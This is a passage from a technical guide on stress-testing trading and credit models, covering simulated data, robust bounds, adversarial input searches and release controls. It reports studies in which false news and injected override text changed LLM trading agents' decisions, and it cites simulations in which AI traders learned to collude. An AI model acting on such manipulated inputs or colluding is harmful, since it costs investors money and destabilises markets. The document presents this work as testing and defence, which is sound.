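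Copulas also need a lot of data. Three hundred companies form 44,850 pairs, and fifteen years contain only about 3,780 trading days, so testers usually assume that a few common factors drive the correlations. A copula for a single day's returns doesn't account for earlier days, so testers combine it with a GARCH or regime-switching model.

### Neural generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. One turns random noise into artificial price histories, and the other classifies histories as real or artificial. Developers train both until the second network is little more accurate than chance. For a diffusion model, developers add noise to real histories in small steps and train a network to reverse each step. They then apply the trained network repeatedly, starting from pure noise, to generate a new history.

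These generators can reproduce patterns that nobody wrote into an equation, such as a link between trading volume and later volatility. Developers can also condition the output on a variable such as volatility, so that a tester can request highly volatile histories. But if she requests more volatility than the training data contain, the network has to extrapolate, and she has little reason to trust the result. Fifteen years of data contain only 189 non-overlapping 20-day histories, and so few of these include crashes that a GAN may copy March 2020 with small changes or leave out such crashes altogether.

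There is also a mathematical limit on the tails. Suppose a network's output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input, which holds for many standard designs, and that the input noise is normal. Then

$$P(\text{output}\ge \text{mean}+t)\le e^{-t^2/(2K^2)}$$

so far enough out, the tail is as thin as a normal distribution's. $K$ can be large enough to make this harmless within the range of the data. It matters for crashes worse than any in the data, and a tester who turns to a generator usually wants exactly those.

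In *Tail-GAN*, Cont, Cucuringu and colleagues (2022) changed the network's training goal to matching the VaR and expected shortfall (the average loss on days beyond VaR) of a set of benchmark trading strategies. They report that the network captured tail risk that other generators trained on data missed. Testing Model A this way would require benchmark strategies that trade somewhat like it.

Another way to judge a generator is to see whether its data are useful for a real task. In *TRADES* (2025), Berti, Prenkaj and Velardi used a diffusion model to simulate exchange orders, trained a price predictor on the simulated data, and tested the predictor on real data. By this measure, their generator was more than three times as good as the best earlier one on both shares they tested. The predictions cover very short horizons, so the result is not evidence about crashes.

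Koshiyama, Firoozye and Treleaven (2019) used GANs to tune and combine trading strategies for 579 assets, and compared this approach with conventional validation methods. The GANs helped where the conventional methods failed to find a profitable strategy. This makes them a useful addition to backtesting, but choosing a more profitable strategy is easier than estimating how often it fails.

### Simulated borrowers

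For Model B, the tester generates applicants first and then their defaults. The two steps correspond to covariate shift and concept drift.

To change the mix of applicants, she draws old applications with unequal probabilities. If she already has some applications from the new population, for instance from a trial on a new app, she can train a classifier to tell new applications from old ones and turn its output into weights:

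$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{old}\mid x)}\times\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

Weighting some records much more heavily than others reduces the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. Raising the share of irregular earners from 10% to 50% makes 10,000 old records equivalent to about 3,600 equally weighted ones. If irregular earners were 1% of the old records, raising their share to 50% would leave the equivalent of about 400. Reweighting also can't add types of applicant that the lender has never accepted.

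To change the default rate for the same features, the tester adds a term to each applicant's log-odds of default:

$$\log\frac{p_i'}{1-p_i'}=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}+a+b\,g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 for members of a chosen group, such as people with variable-rate mortgages, and 0 for everyone else. The term $a$ raises everyone's odds by the same factor, so Model B's predictions become too low, but the model still ranks applicants as well as before. The term $b$ raises only that group's risk, so the ranking gets worse too.

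The tester needs to estimate the starting rates $p_i$ independently of Model B, for example from credit bureau data. If she treats the model's own predictions as the true rates, the model is right by construction whenever the shift is zero, and the test hides its existing errors.

Shifts that look harmless separately can make a model fail when they occur together. In the earlier case, salaried applicants default at 2% and irregular earners at 10%, while Model B predicts 2% and 5%. The model fails if defaults exceed 1.5 times its prediction.

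| Shift | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earners rise from 10% to 20% | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.38 |
| Everyone's odds of default rise by a fifth | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.45 |
| Both | 2.6% | 4.3% | 1.64 (fails) |

These are average rates. To vary the economy from one simulated quarter to the next, testers commonly give all borrowers one shared random factor $Z$, with higher values meaning a worse economy:

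$$p(Z)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)+\sqrt{\rho}\,Z}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

The correlation $\rho$ sets how strongly borrowers depend on this factor. Suppose Model B's average prediction of 4% is exactly right, so it fails when the default rate passes 6%. That happens in about 2% of quarters if $\rho=1\%$, and in about 13% if $\rho=4\%$, the value that the Basel capital rules assign to credit cards. The lender can't estimate $\rho$ well from its own records, because every loan from the same quarter shares one value of $Z$.

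### Checks on a generator

Before using a generator, the tester should compare the output it produces with no shift applied to real data. Real returns have fat tails. If daily returns were normal with constant volatility, a move of more than four standard deviations would occur about once in 63 years. Such moves are much more common in real markets, so a generator that produces hardly any fails this check. Real returns also show volatility clustering, which means that a large move in either direction makes another large move more likely, even though today's return is a poor guide to tomorrow's. The tester can measure this by correlating the sizes of moves on successive days.

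Selecting the market's worst days changes the measured correlation between companies even if the underlying relationship is constant. To check correlations in crises, she should therefore select the worst 5% of days in both the real and the generated data and compare the average correlation in each.

A generator can pass all these checks because its developers fitted it to the same data. A harder test is to hold out a crisis, fit the generator to the remaining data, and count how often it produces one as bad. The simple generator used for Model A earlier, with normal 20-day returns and a standard deviation of 5.4%, fails badly, giving a fall like that of early 2020 (34% in 23 trading days) a probability of about two in a billion. A generator can also produce crashes too often. If such falls occurred in 5% of 23-day periods, fifteen years of real data should contain about eight.

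Abboud and colleagues' comparison of VaR models works as a held-out test because a VaR model is a generator for a single day's loss. The GARCH model with parameters frozen at their 2019 values produced too few large losses to match early 2020, even though it included volatility clustering.

### When the generator is wrong

Critics of simulation object that a test is only as good as its generator, and a small error in the generator can indeed do great damage. Call the generator's distribution $P$ and the real world's $Q$. Relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are:

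$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{Q(\text{history})}{P(\text{history})}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the model fails with probability $p$ under the generator, the nearest world in which it fails with probability $q$ lies at a distance of

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

For the simplified Model A, $p$ is 0.1%. Setting the distance to 0.1 nats and solving for $q$ gives about 3.7%. In that world, each history on which the model fails is about 37 times as likely as under the generator, and every other history is slightly less likely.

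| Failure rate under the generator | Highest rate within 0.01 nats | Highest rate within 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 8.1% |

If Model A is improved until its simulated failure rate drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, the value in the last column falls only from 3.7% to 2.3%. At that point, generator error matters far more than the number of runs.

A distance of 0.1 nats is small by market standards. It corresponds to volatility a third higher than in the generator if the tester compares only total 20-day returns, but only 7% higher if she compares whole daily paths, because the small daily differences add up. She wouldn't quickly detect the 3.7% world from live data, since over 60% of years in it would pass without a failure. Fifteen years of data would probably be enough, but only if the market stayed the same throughout, which a tester worried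 about distribution shift can't assume.

The best reply to the objection is to report the worst failure rate over a whole set of nearby worlds. Glasserman and Xu (2014) showed how in *Robust Risk Measurement and Model Risk*. For any loss $L$ and any distance $\eta$,

$$\max_{D(Q\|P)\le\eta}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\min_{\theta>0}\frac{1}{\theta}\Big(\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\theta L}\big]+\eta\Big)$$

The tester can find the worst world by reweighting the simulated runs she already has, each in proportion to $e^{\theta L}$. To bound the failure rate, she sets $L$ to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the example, $\theta$ is about 3.7, and each failed run counts about 39 times as much as a successful one. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since one failure in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of 0.6%, for which the worst rate within 0.1 nats is 6.6%.

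This bound doesn't cover histories that the generator never produces, because reweighting can't add them. With a block bootstrap, even the worst world contains no day worse than the worst on record. A set defined by the Wasserstein distance, as in Liang's work, includes new histories, but the tester has to search for them. The formula also fails for losses with fat tails, where the average of $e^{\theta L}$ can be infinite. The failure rate doesn't have this problem, because $L$ is never above 1.

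The bound is conservative. Increasing volatility by a third is also a shift of 0.1 nats, but it raises Model A's failure rate to only about 1.0%, compared with the bound of 3.7%. Covering a doubling of volatility requires a distance of about 0.8 nats, which raises the bound to 19%, while the doubling itself produces a failure rate of 6.1%. The bound is higher because the worst world differs from the generator only in ways that hurt this particular model, and real markets rarely change like that unless someone is targeting the model. A firm that demanded low worst-case rates at 0.8 nats would reject many good models. Developers can also use distributionally robust optimisation to fit a model that does as well as possible in its worst nearby world. Fitted this way, Model A would probably hold fewer shares and earn less in ordinary years.

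Nobody can derive the right $\eta$ from theory. The tester can use the relative entropy between past periods as a guide, or run a reverse stress test to find the smallest shift that breaks a chosen limit. If the firm accepts a failure rate of up to 1%, the nearest distribution that breaks this limit is 0.014 nats away, the same distance as a 12% rise in the volatility of 20-day returns. Volatility often rises by more than that within a month, so Model A's owner should be more worried by this result than reassured by the 0.1%.

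### Crowding and simulated traders

None of these market generators can show crowding, in which many funds hold similar positions and sell together. Replayed prices can't show it either, because they stay the same no matter how many funds run Model A.

Suppose that for every 1% fall in shares, each fund running the model sells enough to push them down another 0.02%. That second fall triggers more selling, and so on. With $n$ funds, the total is

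$$\text{total fall}=\frac{\text{initial fall}}{1-0.02\,n}\qquad(n<50)$$

With Model A alone, an initial fall of 4% becomes 4.08%. With forty funds it becomes 20%, and with forty-five it becomes 40%. At fifty the formula has no finite answer, and in practice shares would fall until other investors stepped in to buy. This kind of crowding is the usual explanation for the losses of quantitative funds in August 2007.

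In an agent-based market, prices come from the orders of simulated traders. The tester programs some traders to buy shares that look cheap and others to follow trends, and a simulated exchange matches their orders. She can then add forty copies of Model A, or make the dealers who normally quote prices withdraw when volatility rises.

The results are hard to turn into probabilities. Very different mixes of traders can produce equally realistic fat tails and volatility clustering but react differently when forty copies of Model A start selling. To choose between the mixes, the tester would need to know who placed each real order and why, and outsiders rarely have that data.

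Some researchers now use large language models as the simulated traders. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that these agents trade closer to fundamental value than people do and vary less in their strategies. They did not reproduce the large bubbles that human traders create in experiments, even after dividend shocks or repeated rounds. A tester who uses them in place of human investors will therefore see too few bubbles and crashes. Language models are more suitable as simulated traders if the firm's real competitors also use them.

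### The Bank of England on trading agents

The Bank of England is interested in crowding because of such agents. It has published several warnings and started a simulation project, which has not yet reported results.

Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, gave the first detailed warning, a thought experiment about two future trading algorithms built on deep neural networks. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England's body for risks to the whole financial system. The first algorithm, "Val", looks for shares priced below their fair value. If it outperforms people, investors move money to it and to similar algorithms, and the market becomes more efficient but also more uniform and fragile. Hall compared this with the hedge fund LTCM, which almost collapsed in 1998, and noted that LTCM's VaR calculations left out earlier volatile periods such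 as 1987.

The second, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. It might learn that it earns most in unstable markets and so amplify any shock. Nobody would notice this on a normal day, so an ordinary backtest could miss it. Hall therefore wanted firms to test such algorithms in simulated markets with many agents, to build stress scenarios with adversarial methods, and to look for hidden incentives to amplify shocks. He also wanted firms to repeat the tests, because an algorithm's behaviour can change as it learns from other agents.

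Hall stressed that he was describing possible risks, not anything he saw in the market. He accepted that AI traders might be as diverse as human ones and that new models could even make markets more resilient at first. He called his expectation of greater correlation an "intuition".

He did cite one set of results, from simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. Without being told to collude, their AI traders learned to earn profits almost as high as a full cartel's. Prices became less informative and the market less liquid. This is evidence that harmful behaviour can emerge from profit-seeking alone, at least in a simulated market. But the results concern collusion and don't show that such agents would all sell at once in a crisis.

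The evidence on herding is less alarming so far. In laboratory versions of classic herding experiments, language models have mostly relied on their private information instead of following the crowd, though they can be induced to herd when told to maximise profit. But these experiments give each agent different information, so they don't test what happens when forty funds use the same language model to read the same news. Those funds could all sell without paying attention to one another.

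In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank's deputy governor said in June that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that if agents respond in the same way to the same triggers, they could amplify volatility in a crisis. She suggested studying whether market-wide kill switches would help, and whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

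The simulations she referred to are part of Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, launched that month with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), agents based on language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and the partners plan to compare them with simple rule-based agents, look for what makes their trades correlated, and see whether they amplify a shock. The comparison is useful because any group of traders with similar limits on losses may sell together, whether or not they use AI.

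Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a talk to a quantitative finance workshop (Bank of England, *Speeches*). According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee judged that important financial functions still made only limited use of AI agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it warned that agents could make markets less stable even if each one worked as intended. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover all uses, not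 just trading. Because real markets have so few autonomous agents, the partners in Project Logos have no real episode of AI herding to check their simulated one against.

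## Testing against people who manipulate the inputs

After the random simulations, the tester searches for inputs that someone would choose to make the model fail. Unlike adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure, this search looks for the most damaging input that a particular person could produce.

### Who gains, and what they can change

The limits on the search depend on who the manipulator is.

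| Who | How they gain | What they can change | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival trader | Trades against the model's mistaken orders | Waiting orders on an exchange, recent prices, posts and news | Capital, the risk that someone accepts the orders, market-abuse law |
| Borrower or loan broker | A loan, a lower rate or a commission | Stated income and employment; for a broker, also which applicants to send | Document checks, credit bureau records, fraud law |
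| Card fraudster | Spends other people's money | Amount, time and place of each payment | The price of stolen cards, the card's payment history, blocked cards |
| Insider | A bonus or trading profits | Training data, parameters, limits, test results | Access controls, logs, reviews by colleagues |

An insider can change the model itself instead of its inputs. A researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma did this by changing model parameters. To test for this, the tester alters one component and checks whether the firm's controls detect the change. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) ran backtests on US shares in which they disturbed the market information, strategy, portfolio records or order execution of trading agents built on language models. Small disturbances to a single component could lead an agent to put most of its money into a few positions and suffer large losses.

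### Why random draws miss the worst input

Suppose a credit score is the sum of 50 independent inputs with equal weights, each measured in standard deviations. An applicant who raises every input by 0.1 raises the score by 5. If each input instead moves by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the typical movement is only $0.1\times\sqrt{50}\approx 0.7$. For any linear score with weights $w_i$ and changes of size $\epsilon$:

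$$\text{worst change}=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|,\qquad \text{typical random change}=\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The worst change here is about seven times the typical random one. All 50 random signs point in the worst direction about once in $2^{50}$ draws, or once every 36 years at a million draws a second.

The score has a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the worst change moves it by 0.7 standard deviations. If the lender rejects the lowest fifth of scores and scores are normally distributed, about 70% of the rejected applicants could get a loan this way. But applicants can't change most of what a lender knows about them. If they control only ten of the 50 inputs, the share drops to about 19%. The result depends heavily on these limits, so a tester who sets them carelessly can get a misleading answer.

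### How to run the search

1. Set the limits. For Model B, the tester might let applicants overstate their income by up to 20% if the lender doesn't check payslips. She would not let them change their payment history, which comes from a credit bureau.
2. Search within the limits for the most damaging change. If the tester can calculate the gradient, which gives the model's response to a small change in each input, she follows it in small steps. Models made of decision trees have no useful gradient, so she has to try many combinations instead.
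3. Enforce the constraints during the search. Orders come in whole numbers of shares, a 22-year-old can't have worked for 15 years, and a manipulator can't react to prices that don't exist yet.
4. Run the whole system on the result and measure the loss in money, along with what the manipulation would cost.
5. After adding a defence, search again from the beginning, because the worst input for the old version may not be the worst for the new one.

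The fourth step can change the conclusion. Suppose Model B predicts a 4% default rate for rejected applicants who overstate their income, but 15% of them default. If the lender also makes 5,000 loans to honest applicants, who default at the predicted 4%, the model meets its failure criterion only when more than about 1,100 loans go to applicants who overstated their income. If each default costs $6,000, those 1,100 loans would lose about $1 million instead of the expected $260,000. People acting alone probably wouldn't reach that number in one quarter, but a broker or a tip that spreads online might produce that many.

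### Experiments on order books and forecasts

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) tested models that read an exchange's order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting for a match. Each model used one minute of data on Ford, General Electric or Nvidia shares to predict whether an average price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. The simulated attacker could add orders at the ten best buying and selling prices.

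| Share and model | Accuracy without attack | Change with random orders | Change with optimised orders | Capital for optimised orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | −0.3 points | −18.0 points | $26,808 |
| Ford, feed-forward network | 36.6% | −3.4 points | −29.3 points | $24,055 |
| Ford, recurrent network | 36.4% | −0.9 points | −14.6 points | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, feed-forward network | 35.7% | −1.3 points | −8.1 points | $49,556 |

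The random orders had a budget of over $2 million but did far less harm. Nvidia was harder to attack than Ford because its shares traded less and cost more, about $180 each compared with $9. An attacker could therefore change the average price only in coarse steps.

Goldblum and colleagues point out that these attacks were unrealistic, because the attacker knew the model, the right answer and the orders that other traders would place later in the minute. So they ran a second experiment in which the attacker fixed one pattern of orders in advance, using only past data and a different model. On Ford shares, such patterns caused the recurrent network to misclassify 31% to 40% of the relevant cases it had previously classified correctly. The added orders equalled about 1% of the shares in the order book.

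The recurrent network seemed the hardest of the three Ford models to fool in the first experiment but was the easiest in the second, probably because its gradients were little help to the first search. A tester who relied on that search alone would have picked the wrong model as the safest, so testers should use at least two different kinds of search.

Goldblum and colleagues measured wrong predictions but not trading losses. Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021) measured both in *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*. Their system used the sentiment of tweets to forecast the daily returns of eight randomly chosen S&P 500 shares. If the forecast was high enough, the system bought at the open and sold at the close. The search changed the sentiment data but kept every value within its historical range.

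The forecasts generally got worse, but profits didn't always fall, so counting only forecast errors would have overstated the damage. One search turned a 4.3% gain on BorgWarner shares into a 9.6% loss, while another raised the return on Autodesk from 2.2% to 10.3%. For Charter Communications, a search that pushed the forecasts up cut the average return per trade from 0.32% to 0.17%. But the system traded on 75% of days instead of 40%, so its total return before trading costs barely changed.

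Other early work found weaknesses elsewhere in the system. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) altered the market data stream and tested the attack on three prediction models. In IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, a simulated $10,000 portfolio fell to $7,000 over two years of ordinary market movements, and to $3,800 when the researchers added manipulated tweets. The researchers said the models came from academics and that traders probably didn't use them directly.

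### False news and language-model traders

Trading systems that read news are exposed to manipulation by anyone who can publish it. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave false reports to a simple trading agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Across 15 US shares, the reports changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions, the attack that most security tests cover, changed the decision in only 14%. None of 150 decisions changed when they were repeated without false text, so the effect was not random variation. Using a more capable model only partly protected the agent. In a smaller test with the strongest attacks, false text still changed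 44% of GPT-4o's decisions and 45% of GPT-5's.

The result also depends on how the tester presents the false report. When Wang and Saxena marked the report as adversarial, the report never changed the decisions of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. When they placed the same report among ordinary headlines, it changed 46% of them. A firm that tested only with marked reports would have missed this vulnerability.

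The financial damage was often much smaller than you would expect from these percentages. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered one day's headlines in a 14-month backtest in ways that human readers can't see. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) used a language model to write misinformation aimed at an agent trading Bitcoin.

| Experiment | How often it worked | Financial effect |
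|---|---|---|
| Rizvani and colleagues, one day | The main language model misread 67% or 99% of altered headlines, depending on the method | Average profit about 3% lower; at worst, 17.7 percentage points off the annual return |
| *AutoRedTrader* | 27% of decisions changed | Return of 22.3% instead of 23.5% |
| Wang and Saxena, one false report | 62% of decisions changed in the main test | Average gain of $30 or $125 on $10,000, depending on the direction of the report |
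| Wang and Saxena, repeated for two months | Not reported separately | Average loss of $309 from bad news, average gain of $1,309 from good news |

The victims of false good news made money because the shares happened to rise, and one share produced most of the average gain. They also took more risk, and their largest fall in account value was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average. A tester should therefore run the attack over many market histories, including falling ones. In the backtest by Rizvani and colleagues, the system stayed profitable after the attack, so its owner might never have noticed the loss.

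Some agents may hardly respond to news. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) compared agents that saw real headlines with agents that didn't. The headlines raised the rate at which agents sold shares with bad news by only 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +4.5. Even without the headlines, the agents sold these shares more often than other shares because the prices already looked weak. Ordinary bad news is milder than a false report of an executive's arrest, so this result doesn't contradict the 62%. But a fund can't assume its own agent is as easy to mislead as the one in that experiment.

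A false report is more dangerous when many agents read it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that three newer language models sold their whole position after one false headline. The models did the same after reading the fake press release that, in 2000, cut the value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, one false headline caused a crash in every run. The size of the crash depends on how much of the market such agents control, and nobody knows that share for real markets.

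### Credit and fraud models

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of credit model on loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. The attacks changed only the inputs that applicants can alter. Three of the four attacks used the model's gradients, and the fourth replaced values at random with extreme ones.

They then retrained the models on manipulated applications. This greatly improved resistance to the attack used in training and helped against similar attacks, but did much less against the random corruption. A lender that tests its defence with the same attack it trained on will therefore overrate the defence.

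Card fraudsters can learn from each payment that a bank accepts or declines. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that learns this way and needs much less knowledge of the detector than earlier attacks. The paper reports that it worked on three datasets and against two detection systems.

### How realistic the attacks are

Few manipulators know a competitor's model, but they may not need to. The fixed order patterns that fooled the Ford models came from a different model, and Wang and Saxena assumed that the attacker could only post in public, though also that the post would reach the agent without anyone checking it. A fund that buys its news from an established agency is much less exposed. The attack by Rizvani and colleagues requires someone who can alter a published headline, such as a dishonest editor or a hacker.

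Cost estimates from simulations are probably too low. Goldblum and colleagues put the average cost of an order-book attack at under $1, because few of the attacker's orders led to a trade. Their estimate assumes that other traders don't react to the false orders, and it excludes fees and the risk of prosecution. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, known as spoofing, has been illegal in the United States since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the search by Goldblum and colleagues found patterns that resemble it. Publishing false news to move a share price is also illegal, and the person who wrote the Emulex release went to prison.

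The law doesn't prohibit every way of exploiting a trading algorithm, as a Norwegian case shows. Two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, worked out how an algorithm run by the market maker Timber Hill changed its prices after each trade in rarely traded shares. It changed them as much after small trades as after large ones, and the two men made money from this. The Oslo District Court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

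Timber Hill could have found the weakness with a simple worst-case search, in which a tester looks for any sequence of trades with the algorithm that starts and ends with no shares and earns a profit while nothing else in the market changes. If the tester finds one, a rival can too, and the firm can't count on a court to treat exploiting it as a crime.

### What the defences cost

Adversarial training fits the model to the worst permitted version of each input. For a credit model based on logistic regression, the worst version has a simple formula. With $y=1$ for borrowers who repay, $y=-1$ for those who default, and $C$ as the set of inputs that applicants can change, the lender chooses the weights to minimise

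$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\epsilon\sum_{i\in C}|w_i|}\Big)\Big]$$

The extra term penalises large weights on the changeable inputs, so the model relies less on them. This usually makes it somewhat less accurate on honest applications. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and preserved performance on unaltered data. Their result applies to one lender's loans, so Model B's owner would have to measure the loss of accuracy again.

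Dropping the changeable inputs often does more harm than keeping them. In the score with 50 equal inputs, removing ten loses 20% of the score's variance. If the lender keeps them and a random half of all applicants exaggerate each of the ten by 0.1 standard deviations, the distortion equals only 0.5% of the variance. Dropping them would do less harm only if the exaggeration exceeded about 0.7 standard deviations per input.

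A monotonic constraint forces the model's prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises. For example, Model B's predicted risk could never fall when an applicant's debts rise, so taking on a small extra debt couldn't improve the score. The constraint doesn't stop people from overstating their income, because a higher income still lowers the predicted risk, but it makes the search for the worst case exact. The worst case is always the highest income and lowest debts that the limits allow. The constraint reduces accuracy only slightly if the true relation runs in one direction, and more if it doesn't. The lender can measure the loss by fitting the model with and without the constraint and comparing accuracy on honest applications.

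Input checks catch impossible or unusual values, but Deza and colleagues found damaging inputs within the historical range. Checks on the wording of news have a similar weakness. Wang and Saxena found that their agent responded to signs of credibility that real breaking news also carries, so a filter strict enough to block the false reports would also block many true ones.

Having a second stage review the news worked better. Wang and Saxena gave the false reports to three analyst agents, and another agent combined their conclusions before the trader acted. This cut the proportion of changed decisions from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated as equals instead, the proportion stayed at 74%, because the debate produced an apparent consensus around the false report. The review blocked almost no honest trades, but this is weak evidence, since the trader wanted to trade only one of the eight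 stocks in the test. The review also takes time, during which a true report loses its value.

Limits set outside the model don't depend on detecting false reports. In the simulated market with 400 agents, hard loss limits and automatic halts prevented the crashes. Wang and Saxena also propose limiting how far one unconfirmed report can change a position, though they didn't test this. Suppose Model A's owner set that limit at 2% of its $50 million, or $1 million. If a false report led the model to buy $1 million of a share that then fell 20%, the fund would lose $200,000. It would take 25 such losses within 20 trading days to reach the $5 million loss that counts as failure. The limit would also apply to true reports, so the fund would give up some of the profit from acting on them early.

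## Releasing a model and watching for drift

A model that has passed all these tests has still never traded or lent money in the market where the firm will use it. Firms can release it in steps, first without real orders or loans, then on a small scale, and finally at full scale. Each step risks more money but produces evidence that the earlier tests couldn't.

### From shadow running to full size

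In shadow running, the model receives live data and makes decisions, but the firm doesn't act on them. Suppose the owner of Model A does this for three months. Each evening, the tester feeds the day's data to the backtest code and compares its orders with those the live system produced. If they differ, the live system may be receiving prices late, or the backtest may be using figures that the data supplier corrected afterwards. A few days are often enough to find such faults, but profit takes much longer to judge. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from three months of returns has a standard error of about 2, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1.5 would show a loss almost a quarter of the time.

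Shadow orders don't move prices, so the firm has to send real orders to measure its trading costs. It might start with $1 million, which is 2% of Model A's capital. If the measured cost of an order varies with a standard deviation of 0.5%, mostly because prices move while the order waits, 2,500 independent orders give the average cost to within about 0.02 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a cost of 0.05% from one of 0.10%.

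However, costs measured at 2% of full size will understate those at full size. By a common rule of thumb, an order's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, so an order fifty times larger moves the price about seven times as far. The firm should therefore increase the size in stages, say to 10% and then 30%, and continue only if costs at each stage stay close to the forecast.

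A firm should also expect lower live returns than in the backtest. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026), which used twelve months of live data for 1,694 strategies, found that when strategies were launched after an unusually good period for their type, their backtests overstated how they ranked among similar strategies. Firms have an incentive to launch at such times because backtests look best then.

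In shadow running, Model B scores every applicant while the old model still decides. The lender learns where the two disagree, but not how the applicants the old model rejected would have repaid. Next, the lender can let Model B decide on a random 5% of applications. That produces about 250 loans a quarter, with 10 expected defaults and a standard deviation of about 3. Even a year later, the lender could hardly tell a default rate of 4% from one of 6%, so a trial this small can reveal only large errors. Using 25% of applications would put more money at risk, but the difference would be clear, because the lender would be comparing 50 defaults with 75.

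The firm should decide before each step what result would stop the release. It also has to repeat some of the testing after refitting the model. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that may call for new tests, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. To catch such a change, the tester should compare each month's version with the last one that passed the full tests, not only with the previous month's.

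### Order limits, loss limits and kill switches

Pre-trade controls block orders that break preset limits. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the British version of an EU rule on algorithmic trading, includes limits on an order's price, its size and the number of messages sent to the exchange. Another control disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on. This guards against runaway programs like the one that ruined the American broker Knight Capital in 2012.

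ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't override, from soft blocks, which warn them earlier. When an algorithm splits up an order, ESMA also expects firms to check both the individual pieces and their total. If a firm limited each order to $250,000 but set no limit on the total, a faulty loop could buy $20 million of shares by sending a hundred orders of $200,000.

None of these controls checks whether the order is a good idea. If Model A buys the wrong share in a normal quantity at a normal price, the order goes through.

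Loss limits instead act on losses that have already happened. Suppose the owner stops Model A when it has lost 8% of its capital, to keep the loss below the 10% that counts as failure. A kill switch cancels every order that has not yet traded, but the fund still owns its shares. If it began with $30 million in shares and $20 million in cash, it now has $26 million in shares, and a further fall of 3.8% before it can sell takes the loss to 10%. On 16 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 12% in a day. Even if the switch worked, a fall like that would take the loss to 14%.

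For Model B, the equivalent controls are caps on the number of loans per day, per broker and per level of predicted risk. They limit how much the lender can lose while it waits to learn whether the predictions were right.

### The population stability index

Lenders commonly check for changes in their applicants with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a variable, such as income or the credit score itself, into $B$ bins. With $q_j$ as the share of the reference population in bin $j$ and $p_j$ as the current share,

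$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{B}(p_j-q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose the lender expects 20% of applicants in each of five bins:

| Bin | Expected | Found | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis, who did not link them to sample size or to any defined amount of change. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) also found that users applied them without reference to error rates.

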